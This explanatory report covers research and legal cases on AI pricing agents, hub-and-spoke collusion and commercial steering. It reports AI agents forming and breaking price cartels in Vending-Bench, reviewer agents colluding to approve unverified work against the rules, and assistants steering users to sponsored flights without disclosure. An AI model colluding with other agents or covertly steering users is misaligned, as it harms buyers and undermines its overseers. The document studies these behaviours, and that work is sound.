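The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested sellers that could also write to each other. Five buyer agents and five seller agents traded metal for 30 rounds in a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices and the auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. In half of the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

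Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike. The effect on the prices buyers paid was less clear. Trades averaged 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The sellers with messages also earned less in total, 451 against 613. Since their average price was higher, they must have sold fewer lots.

Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to 96.26. The average price was almost the same, 96.16, when the sellers also expected an overseer to read their messages.

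Agrawal and colleagues take 90, the midpoint between 80 and 100, as the competitive price, but little in the market pushes prices there. Five buyers and five sellers each trade one lot per round, so everyone can trade at any price in that range, and a seller gains nothing by undercutting. Their results are better evidence of how agents split the gains from trade than of whether they can sustain a cartel against cheating.

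Other auction agents went further when they could chat. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes agents that agreed on price floors and took turns making the profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. For example, 75% of games with Grok 4 and 32% of games with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7 or more on the post's scale of illegality. These models are from 2025, and such scores depend heavily on who or what assigns them.

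Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents operate competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only agent in five runs to propose price collusion, that Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and that GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote that its plan was "technically collusion, which is risky" and went ahead with it.

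The agents made price agreements more easily than they kept them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run of the test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance. The broken truces may not explain its lead, because it behaved ruthlessly in other ways too, but they evidently did not prevent it. A court could still treat the agents' emails as evidence of an agreement, even one they quickly broke.

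### After collusion has formed

An operator that discovers two agents colluding could remove the incentive to collude or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026) tested both responses in *Sticky Collusion*, though the task involved no prices. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each checked a piece of computer code for errors and then judged the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve only after reading the other's complete log. The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but a message could hold only 200, so rejection was the only verdict that complied with the rules. However, the agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, and approving usually earned those points.

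Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved anyway. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and continued from there under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models, for 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents approved.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
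|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for approving | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, fresh agent replaces one colluder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, fresh agent replaces one colluder | 33% | 79% | 49% |
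| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. The agents' memory was then enough to sustain it. After part of the memory was deleted, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, though sometimes at a much lower rate.

The zeros for replacing one colluder are slightly misleading. The pair stopped colluding because the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts (in the order of the table's columns). While the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve it too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs that kept one colluder, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs that kept one colluder and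 4 of 15 with two new agents. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run of both kinds. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from another company.

Removing the character limit that had caused the collusion worked best. When Cahyono lifted it and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded read the logs and approved faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as collusion. Approving on the basis of a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can satisfy, and neither agent threatened to retaliate if the other stopped. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, the GPT-6-Luna agents admitted that it had not, even though their partner lost points as a result. In a smaller test with a different task, the behaviour continued in only 1 of 25 episodes after GPT-6-Luna was told that the reward had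 ended.

Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two markets, but neither gave a usable test. In a market with two sellers, new agents started with prices above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluder raised prices instead of restoring competition. In the double auction that Agrawal and colleagues had designed, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and continued at the last price.

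Agents that check each other's code keep their history in their own memory, where an operator can delete it. In a market with public prices, part of the history is also in the prices. If a firm replaced its pricing agent overnight, the new one would still see both sellers charging 16 the next morning.

### Petrol stations, online shops and the sceptics

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. If the software had just helped each station choose better prices, a station should have gained from it whatever its neighbours used. The pattern is consistent with weaker competition between the programs, but it does not show whether they punished price cuts or just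 failed to undercut each other.

Fish and colleagues cite this study and Musolff's 2022 work on online sellers as field evidence supporting concerns about pricing algorithms. They also cite Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Lower costs or better estimates of what each customer will pay could also explain that difference. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have started using generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent for large-scale field data.

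The laboratory markets favour collusion, which is a fair reason for scepticism. Most have two sellers, who meet hundreds of times and face steady costs. High prices never attract a new competitor. But many real markets are also small. A driver may have only two or three petrol stations within reach, and the German results come from this kind of local competition. The time agents need to settle can also be realistic. Two patient agents in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues took 195 periods on average, which is more than six months if they change prices daily but about eight days if they change them hourly.

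New entrants make high prices harder to sustain. Existing firms have more reason to undercut each other when they expect a newcomer, and the newcomer may not keep its own price high. Bichler and colleagues tested one algorithm that priced just below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its price high and both prices fell. A market open to rivals of this kind would be much better protected from collusion than one in which every firm buys a similar agent.

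Several of the experiments also lack a competitive starting point. If fresh agents begin above the monopoly price, as they did in Cahyono's market test, a high price later on is poor evidence of coordination. Keppo and colleagues reply, correctly, that high prices hurt customers whatever the cause, but a firm has reason to correct mistakes that cost it money. One of Tran and Yu's untrained models charged so much that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit, which no firm would accept for long. The cases where high prices are profitable for the firms are more worrying, as with the agents that Fish and colleagues told to focus on long-run profit.

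### Buyers with agents of their own

Most of these experiments have no buyers' agents. A formula converts prices into sales, so nobody on the buying side can bargain, wait or look elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues did include buyers' agents, which had mixed success. When sellers couldn't talk, buyers paid 87.71 on average and kept about 61% of the gain from each trade. When sellers were under pressure to keep their margins up, buyers paid 96.26 and kept about 19%. But buyers also walked away from some deals, so the sellers earned no more in total than without the pressure, despite the higher price per lot.

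The experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that comparing every offer, as shopping agents can, helps lower prices but isn't enough to make them competitive. They tested pricing agents with full records in a market with two slightly different products, and in one where all customers buy from the cheaper seller, as if each had a perfect comparison agent. Prices were somewhat lower in the second market but still well above the competitive level.

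Bargaining in private might achieve more. When one of the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested could not see its rival's prices, two-thirds of the excess disappeared. Buyers' agents that obtained confidential discounts could similarly hide prices from rival sellers throughout a market, but buyers' agents could not bargain this way in any of these experiments.

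## Intermediaries that help sellers coordinate

The sellers' agents in these experiments had to reach a high price by themselves, and few of them punished a rival that undercut. An intermediary that serves all the sellers could do much of this for them. As the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, it can pass private information between sellers, recommend or set their prices, detect undercutting, and punish the seller responsible by ranking it lower or excluding it.

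### What a hub can do

Sellers rarely know each other's costs, stocks or discounts. If one of the two sellers in the worked example sees the other cut its price from 16 to 15, it can't tell whether the rival is cheating or clearing old stock, and it may start a price war by mistake. A hub that passes on the rival's stock figures makes this mistake less likely.

A recommended price solves a different problem by helping sellers choose a price and move to it together. With a high enough discount factor, the two sellers could settle at 12, 14 or 16, but a seller that moves from 12 to 16 alone loses its sales until the other follows. If the hub recommends the same price to both at the same time, neither has to go first or contact the other.

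Faster detection makes it easier for sellers to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers both post a price of 16 but can give buyers private discounts, and each learns of the other's undercutting only after ten days. With a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting is worth about 2,814 and staying at 16 only 2,160, so the high price does not last. Now suppose the marketplace, which handles every payment, sends each seller a daily report of what the other really charged. A seller who undercuts then earns 432 for only one day. Cutting the lag from ten days to one lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the high price from 0.933 to 0.5, so the two sellers can hold the price at 16 even if the report contains no advice about prices.

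Punishment by the hub also costs the sellers less. Without a hub, the loyal seller punishes a cheat by returning to 10, which gives up its own profit. A marketplace can instead move the cheat so far down the search results that it sells only the 40 units it sold before. The cheat then earns about 216 that day, no more than if it had kept its price at 16, so even a seller that cares nothing about future profit has no reason to undercut. Buyers also lose the period at 10 that a price war would have given them.

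### A letter and a booking system

The leading American case began in 1934, when the manager of Interstate Circuit, a cinema chain that dominated the showing of new films in several Texas cities, wrote to eight film distributors. Together they supplied about three-quarters of the first-class feature films in the United States. He said Interstate would keep doing business with them only if they required the cheaper cinemas that showed films later to charge at least 25 cents for an adult evening ticket and barred those cinemas from showing the films in double bills.

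Each letter named all eight distributors as addressees, so each could see that the others were considering the same demand. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the other seven, but if all eight imposed them, all could expect to earn more. The distributors complied, although the government had no evidence that they had spoken to each other.

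In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from the letter and their nearly unanimous response. It added that such an agreement was not necessary, because it was enough that the distributors had joined the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

Justice Owen Roberts dissented because he thought each distributor had a good reason to accept Interstate's terms regardless of what the others did, since refusing meant losing Interstate's cinemas. The same doubt arises with any powerful hub, since sellers may all obey a marketplace because each of them needs it, without any agreement among themselves. The legal scholar Barak Orbach argued in 2019 that judges and scholars had misdescribed the facts of the case, and that the circumstantial evidence was too weak to support the verdict.

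American lawyers call such an arrangement a wheel without a rim, because each seller (a spoke) is linked to the intermediary (the hub) but not to the other sellers. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), one broker helped many people obtain loans by fraud, but no borrower gained from anyone else's loan, so the Supreme Court found several separate conspiracies. Rival sellers do depend on each other to keep a price up, so a link between them is more plausible when one intermediary sets their prices.

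In *Eturas*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2016, the hub was a booking system that the Lithuanian company Eturas licensed to competing travel agencies. In August 2009, Eturas sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% limit on discounts for online bookings. It also changed the software to automatically reduce larger discounts to 3%. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

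An agency that read the message could expect its rivals to limit their discounts to 3% too, and the cap applied that limit even at agencies that did nothing. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies. The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency knew of it. But a court could presume that agencies which knew of it had taken part in the collusion, unless they had openly objected, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption, such as proof that they regularly gave larger discounts.

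An AI agent that reads every system message would leave a log showing when each one arrived. It is less clear whether a firm knows what its agent has read but never passed on. If a firm's agent accepts the platform's default settings, the firm could end up with a cap like this one without any employee considering it.

### RealPage and the rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Two of its programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on records from competing landlords. The records included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It put RealPage's share of the American market for such software at 80%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma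 Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*.

The private data allegedly included the rents tenants actually paid and the discounts they received. Advertised rents can hide price cuts. A landlord that advertises $2,000 a month and gives one month free on a year's lease charges an average of about $1,833 a month. Rivals can see the advertised rent but not the free month. Signed leases show both, so a hub that collects them could shorten the time a discount stays hidden, as in the two-seller example. The department alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share the data and to align their pricing through the software. Its case did not depend on landlords using the data to police each other.

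Part of the alleged alignment came from rules that RealPage called "guardrails". The software set a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and it would recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose rivals' rents run from $1,800 to $2,200, and the model's first estimate for an apartment is equally likely to be $1,700 or $2,300. The floor raises the $1,700 estimate to $1,800, so the average recommendation is $2,050 instead of $2,000, although the forecast of demand is the same. If every landlord followed such a rule exactly, the lowest rent in town could not fall.

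Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations, as Newsday notes, but RealPage made it easy to do so. Its "auto-accept" feature put recommended rents into effect automatically, and its advisers worked with the landlords. The Justice Department also alleged that Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, gave its rival Willow Bridge its standard auto-accept settings, including its limits on how far the software could move rents each day and week. Better forecasting would hardly explain why a rival needed that information.

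Some of the other evidence is more ambiguous. The Justice Department quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data could help the landlord identify days when it could raise a rent by $50 instead of $10. A well-informed landlord acting alone might do the same. Another landlord described the use of other subscribers' private data as "classic price fixing", but a customer's remark does not establish that the practice was illegal.

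ProPublica reported that prosecutors also said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This increase is weak evidence of the software's effect without a comparison to rents in similar nearby buildings that did not use it. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

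### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. Each of the main terms addresses a different part of RealPage's alleged conduct.

| Alleged practice | What RealPage must do now |
|---|---|
| Calculating a landlord's rent from rivals' private data | Use only the landlord's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
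| Training its models on current private data | Use data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| A firm price floor and a loose price ceiling | Apply equal percentage limits up and down, which each landlord chooses |
| Steps that encouraged landlords to accept recommendations | Let each landlord configure auto-accept, and offer no incentive to accept |
| Meetings where rivals discussed pricing | Keep pricing strategies, and trends drawn from private data, out of its meetings |

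One exception covers new buildings, which have too little history for the software to work with. For these, RealPage may use records from another owner's property only if that property is in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same records for two rival owners in the same area. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

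Critics think the settlement leaves the main problem in place. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI 2026) asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. RealPage took the terms as approval of changes it had already made or planned.

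Hepner's objection holds in the worked market, where both prices are public. A service could tell both sellers to charge 16 and, if either cut its price, tell the other to charge 10, without using any private data. The settlement makes such a scheme harder to run, because RealPage is not allowed to stop landlords from rejecting its recommendations or to reward them for accepting. But the settlement still lets one company recommend rents to many competing landlords.

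A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026), but RealPage still faces other claims. A federal court there refused to dismiss the claims of the states that sued alongside the Justice Department, so their case can continue (Perlman, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, 2026). In the District of Columbia, a judge has called off a jury trial planned for March 2027 (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

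The tenants' own lawsuits, which began in 2022, have produced the largest payments. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the companies deny wrongdoing, that the court has not ruled on the allegations, and that claims against RealPage continue. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. No court has tested these estimates, which would amount to $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500.

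The Justice Department has also settled with several landlords, including Greystar and Willow Bridge. *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, a note by the law firm Crowell, describes the department's position that it needs no evidence of direct communication between the landlords. This position resembles the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*, with a software contract in place of the letter. The settlements do not establish whether a court would accept this position.

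### What a pricing service has to gain

In the worked example, the sellers' high price raises the marketplace's commission by only 28 a day. A pricing service might earn much more from that price, depending on what its software does when a client leaves.

A seller will pay no more for the software than the software adds to its profit. Suppose the software always charges 16 for both sellers. Each earns 216 a day, but either could cancel its subscription, charge 15.99 and earn 432 a day while its rival's software stays at 16. Neither would pay anything for such a service, because each could earn more by leaving while the other stays.

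The result changes if the software cuts the remaining client's price to 10 the day after the other leaves. Leaving then earns 432 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a daily fee of f, a seller stays if

(216 − f) / (1 − 0.95) ≥ 432, which means f ≤ 194.40.

The service could therefore collect almost 389 a day from the two sellers, or nine-tenths of their combined profit of 432. Competition from other pricing services would reduce the fee, but the service has a much stronger incentive than the marketplace to help sellers coordinate.

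*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) examines a service without such a threat. In Harrington's model, an outside developer designs one algorithm for competing firms and wants to earn as much as possible from selling it. The algorithm makes prices follow demand more closely without raising the average price, so customers pay more when demand is strong and less when it is weak. The firms earn more and customers are worse off overall, especially when the products are close substitutes.

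A shared pricing service can hurt customers even when it has not weakened competition. A ban on collusion would not prevent this harm, and higher profits alone would not show that the firms using the service had colluded.

### One agency bidding for rivals

A hub that makes decisions for several competitors may not need threats. Search advertisers often leave their bidding to a marketing agency, and one agency may represent several rivals. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses how such an agency can lower the prices its clients pay, at the expense of the platform selling the advertising space.

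Suppose a platform sells two ad slots on a page. The top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60. The highest bidder gets the top slot, and each winner pays the next bid below its own for each click. A click is worth 10 to advertiser A, 8 to B and 4 to C.

If they bid separately, C bids 4. B can have the lower place at 4 a click and make 60 × (8 − 4) = 240. B would prefer the top place at any price below 5.60, because at 5.60 it would make the same amount, 100 × (8 − 5.60) = 240. So B bids 5.60. A bids 10, wins the top place and pays 5.60 a click.

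B's bid determines what A pays but doesn't affect what B pays. An agency that bids for both can therefore lower B's bid to 4.01, just above C's, without either client losing its place.

| Per day | Separate bids | One agency for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for the top place | 560 | 401 |
| B pays for the lower place | 240 | 240 |
| Platform's revenue | 800 | 641 |

B has no reason to break the arrangement. To take the top place, it would have to outbid A and pay 10 a click, more than a click is worth to it. The platform would also find the arrangement hard to spot, because it doesn't know what a click is worth to B. An independent advertiser that valued a click at 4.025 would bid 4.01 for the same reason that B bid 5.60. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta also consider an agency that chooses only bids that could pass as independent. Even then, the platform can lose revenue.

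*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions and used mergers between ad agencies to measure the effect of having fewer agencies bid. The average increase in concentration from those mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. Some of the fall might come from the larger agencies' better data and bidding tools. Even so, this is firmer evidence than comparing prices before and after advertisers hire an agency, because a merger changes who bids for an advertiser without the advertiser choosing a new agency.

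### When rivals use the same AI model

If two shops' pricing agents run on the same company's model, the shops share a supplier, but that supplier may do none of what RealPage allegedly did. It doesn't normally monitor the shops' market or decide how a marketplace ranks them. The model may recommend a price to each shop, but it bases each recommendation on that shop's own instructions and data.

A provider that runs the model on its own servers receives both shops' instructions, which might include costs and planned prices. Nothing passes from one shop to the other if the provider keeps each client's data separate and doesn't train on it. If it trains later models on the data, some information could reach the rival, though probably late and diluted. The RealPage settlement deals with a similar risk by requiring training data to be old. A shop that downloads the model and runs it on its own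 computers doesn't send the provider any data.

The CMA warns that a company selling pricing advice can itself break competition law if it uses confidential information from each of several rivals to advise them. A model provider that offered a specialised pricing service using data from all its clients would be in much the same position as RealPage. Selling access to a general model is different, although one company could do both.

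Agents running on different models have also reached high prices, so experiments have not shown that sharing a model causes them. A better test would start with two identical agents, switch one to an equally capable model from another company, keep the instructions and data the same, and compare prices over many runs.

When competing shops share a model, a change by its provider could still shift many of their prices on the same day. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, a few lines of instructions affected how high the agents priced, so altering the default instructions or releasing a new version might be enough. The change could also lower prices, for example if the provider told the model to ignore a rival's likely retaliation. Nobody seems to have demonstrated either effect in a real market.

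The evidence that common tools help sellers coordinate is much better for tools that give an intermediary control over rivals' decisions or access to their private data than for a model that rivals' agents merely share. The *Eturas* software limited discounts directly, and the study of Google auctions measured what happened when agencies merged. The government described a plausible way for RealPage to align rents, but the settlements left its allegations untested. It remains a conjecture that running agents on the same model raises rivals' prices without shared data or common instructions.

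### Better forecasts or weaker competition

Landlords have an innocent reason to use the same software if it predicts demand better than they can. Suppose an employer announces 2,000 new jobs in a town. Good software predicts that demand will rise, and the landlords who use it all raise rents in the same week. Without it, they would still have raised rents, but later and less evenly. If the employer closes, the software should recommend lower rents before too many apartments stand empty.

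Prices that move together fit both explanations. The direction of the moves is more informative. Better forecasts should produce cuts as well as increases, and should help landlords fill apartments that would otherwise stay vacant. Forecasting can't justify a rule that allows large increases but stops cuts at a floor. And if a landlord could earn more by charging less than the recommended rent while rivals kept their rents unchanged, the recommendation reflects something other than that landlord's independent interest.

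In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a 2024 study of American apartment buildings, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence of both better forecasting and coordination. Buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others in good times and lowered them more in bad times, which is consistent with better forecasting. But rents were also higher where more of the local competitors used the software. A model in which landlords coordinated fitted the data better than one in which each maximized its own profit, and implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent per apartment. That estimate depends on how well the model describes what landlords would have charged independently.

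The RealPage settlement may allow a more direct test. If private data from rivals only improved the forecasts, landlords who lose it should fill their apartments less efficiently, but average rents would have no particular reason to fall. If the data helped keep rents up, rents should fall compared with similar buildings that never used the software, and the drop should be largest where RealPage's clients own most of the apartments. RealPage began letting clients remove the private data in 2024, before the settlement, so researchers would need to know when each landlord did so.

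## Intermediaries that steer buyers' agents

Buyers can overpay even when sellers compete if an intermediary directs them, or their agents, to an offer because it earns the intermediary money rather than because it suits the buyer. This is usually called steering. It doesn't require a cartel, so nobody has to detect or punish price cuts, and even a seller that doesn't care about future profit can take part.

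### One steered sale

Suppose one seller in the example market charges 10 and the other charges 16 for the same product. A buyer asks a shopping assistant to find the product. The more expensive seller pays the assistant 3 for each sale it wins from the cheaper seller. The assistant recommends the offer at 16, and the buyer accepts without looking further.

| Per unit | Buyer goes to the seller at 10 | Buyer goes to the seller at 16 | Change |
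|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 10 | 16 | 6 more |
| Assistant receives | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Profit of the seller at 16 | 0 | 2.40 | +2.40 |
| Marketplace's commission | 1 | 1.60 | +0.60 |
| Profit of the seller at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer's loss of 6 equals the combined gain of the assistant, the expensive seller and the marketplace. The marketplace gains 0.60 without doing anything, because its commission is a tenth of the price. The seller at 10 loses a sale but no profit, since it was breaking even.

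The seller at 16 could pay the assistant up to 5.40, its whole profit on the sale. If several expensive sellers compete for the recommendation, most of that profit will go to the assistant. The seller at 10 makes no profit, so it can't pay for the recommendation without raising its price. If it paid 3, its costs would rise to 12, and because it keeps 90% of the price, it would have to charge 13.33 to break even. If every seller has to pay the assistant 3, the competitive price becomes 13.33, and the buyer pays 3.33 more than before even if the assistant always picks the cheapest offer. That might be a reasonable price for the assistant's work, but the buyer is never billed for it separately.

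A buyer who looks at both offers will not pay 16 for something they can get for 10. Steering is easier when the products differ and the buyer can't tell whether the more expensive one is better.

Three situations can produce the same loss. A seller may pay the assistant secretly, as in the example. It may pay for an advertisement that the buyer or their agent can recognise as one. Or it may pay the assistant nothing, while the marketplace and the seller each exploit the mistakes of an agent that is trying to serve its buyer.

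### Assistants with a sponsor

In experiments on secret payment, researchers put the sponsorship in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to a model and which the user normally doesn't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models this way, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models, ten of them open-weight. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a site with three sponsoring airlines. A user flying to Mumbai could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. The models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials, and the ten open models averaged 46.9%. Travellers who always followed that advice would overpay by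 about $350 a trip on average.

The users had little chance of noticing. In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper airline, but the open models still brought up the sponsored alternative 42% of the time. In 72% of those replies, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1.0% of trials, and the two OpenAI models never did. The models could evidently tell which flight was the better deal. But a user has to think of asking, and an agent that completes purchases by itself may never show its user a table. An operator could also instruct the model what to put in the table, but Maier and colleagues did not test this.

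The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old, and several of the others are small. The rate for GPT-4o was also unstable. The original results imply about 71%, compared with 45% in the repeat, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. The experiments show that models often follow an operator's commercial hint at the user's expense, but not how often the large commercial assistants receive such hints.

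The operator's instructions also affect how a model describes sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares models told to promote sponsored books with models that only had sponsored books among their options. The models told to promote used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest, and they were much more likely to attach warnings to the unsponsored ones. Outright false claims were rare. Models without that instruction described both kinds of book in much the same way, so selling a place in the list need not bias the descriptions.

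### Advertisements that an agent can recognise

Companies have so far mostly chosen labelled advertising. ChatGPT can show users on its Free and Go plans ads below its answers, and Google places ads around and within its AI Overviews, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). OpenAI's ad pilot, which began in January 2026, reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

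A labelled ad below an answer does not steer anyone if the answer would have been the same without it, and a person can also discount the ad. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether buyers' agents do so, using a mock online shop called ACES. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying each product's position, price and rating, and whether it had a label such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick one product for a typical shopper.

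From the choices, the researchers estimated a score for every feature. A product's score is the sum of its features' scores, and the chance that the agent buys product i is

e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the products).

If two products' scores differ by 1, for example, the agent picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The first and last two rows of the table apply the published estimates to the top row's advantage and to the worked market's prices.

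| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases from the top row, all else equal | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| A product with a 10% chance, once labelled "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same product, once labelled "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of buying at 16 instead of 10, both in one row | 32% | 32% | 26% |
| The same, with the offer at 16 in the top row and the offer at 10 below | 61% | 57% | 34% |

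The agents penalized sponsored products, but only slightly. Paying for a labelled place in the top row still improves a product's odds of being chosen, because the position raises them more than the label lowers them. Compared with an unlabelled place in the bottom row, a labelled place in the top row nearly triples the odds with Claude Sonnet 4, but raises them by only about 8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

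The marketplace can steer agents more strongly with its "Overall Pick" badge. The badge could let a seller raise its price without losing sales, by 65% when the buyer's agent was GPT-4.1 and by 138% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. A marketplace that quietly sold the badge, or awarded it to whichever product earned the most commission, would steer agents with a label they treat as honest advice.

The last two rows extrapolate the estimates, because the price changes in the experiment were probably smaller than 60%. They also describe products that differ in ways an agent might value. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper listing only about 9% of the time.

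Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, and position still mattered when they read a plain text list instead of a page. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

### Affonso's market without any deals

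Affonso simulates a marketplace and its sellers, each learning by trial and error, without any contact, how to profit from such biases. The market has one platform, six sellers and one buyer's agent. The sellers' qualities range from 0.90 down to 0.20 and their prices from 0.49 down to 0.32. Prices are fixed, so buyers lose by getting worse products for their money, not by paying more for the same product.

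Each seller decides how heavily to tune its product description to the agent and how much to bid for a prominent place. The platform decides how to weight bids and quality in its ranking, which product gets a badge, and whether to show a decoy, an inferior offer that makes another look good. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning, the table-of-scores method from the pricing experiments.

The buyer's agent doesn't learn. It is a formula that scores each product as

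0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for biases,

and turns the scores into choices by the same rule as in the ACES estimates. A place among the top three adds 0.90, with another 0.40 for first place. A badge adds 1.20, and each of three levels of tuning adds up to 0.50.

Affonso repeated each 20,000-round simulation 100 times and measured consumer surplus over the last 40% of the rounds. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the product bought minus its price.

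| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from the fair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair baseline: ranking by quality, no tuning or bids) | 0.303 | – |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both learn, the loss is more than twice the 17.4% it would be if the two effects added up. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

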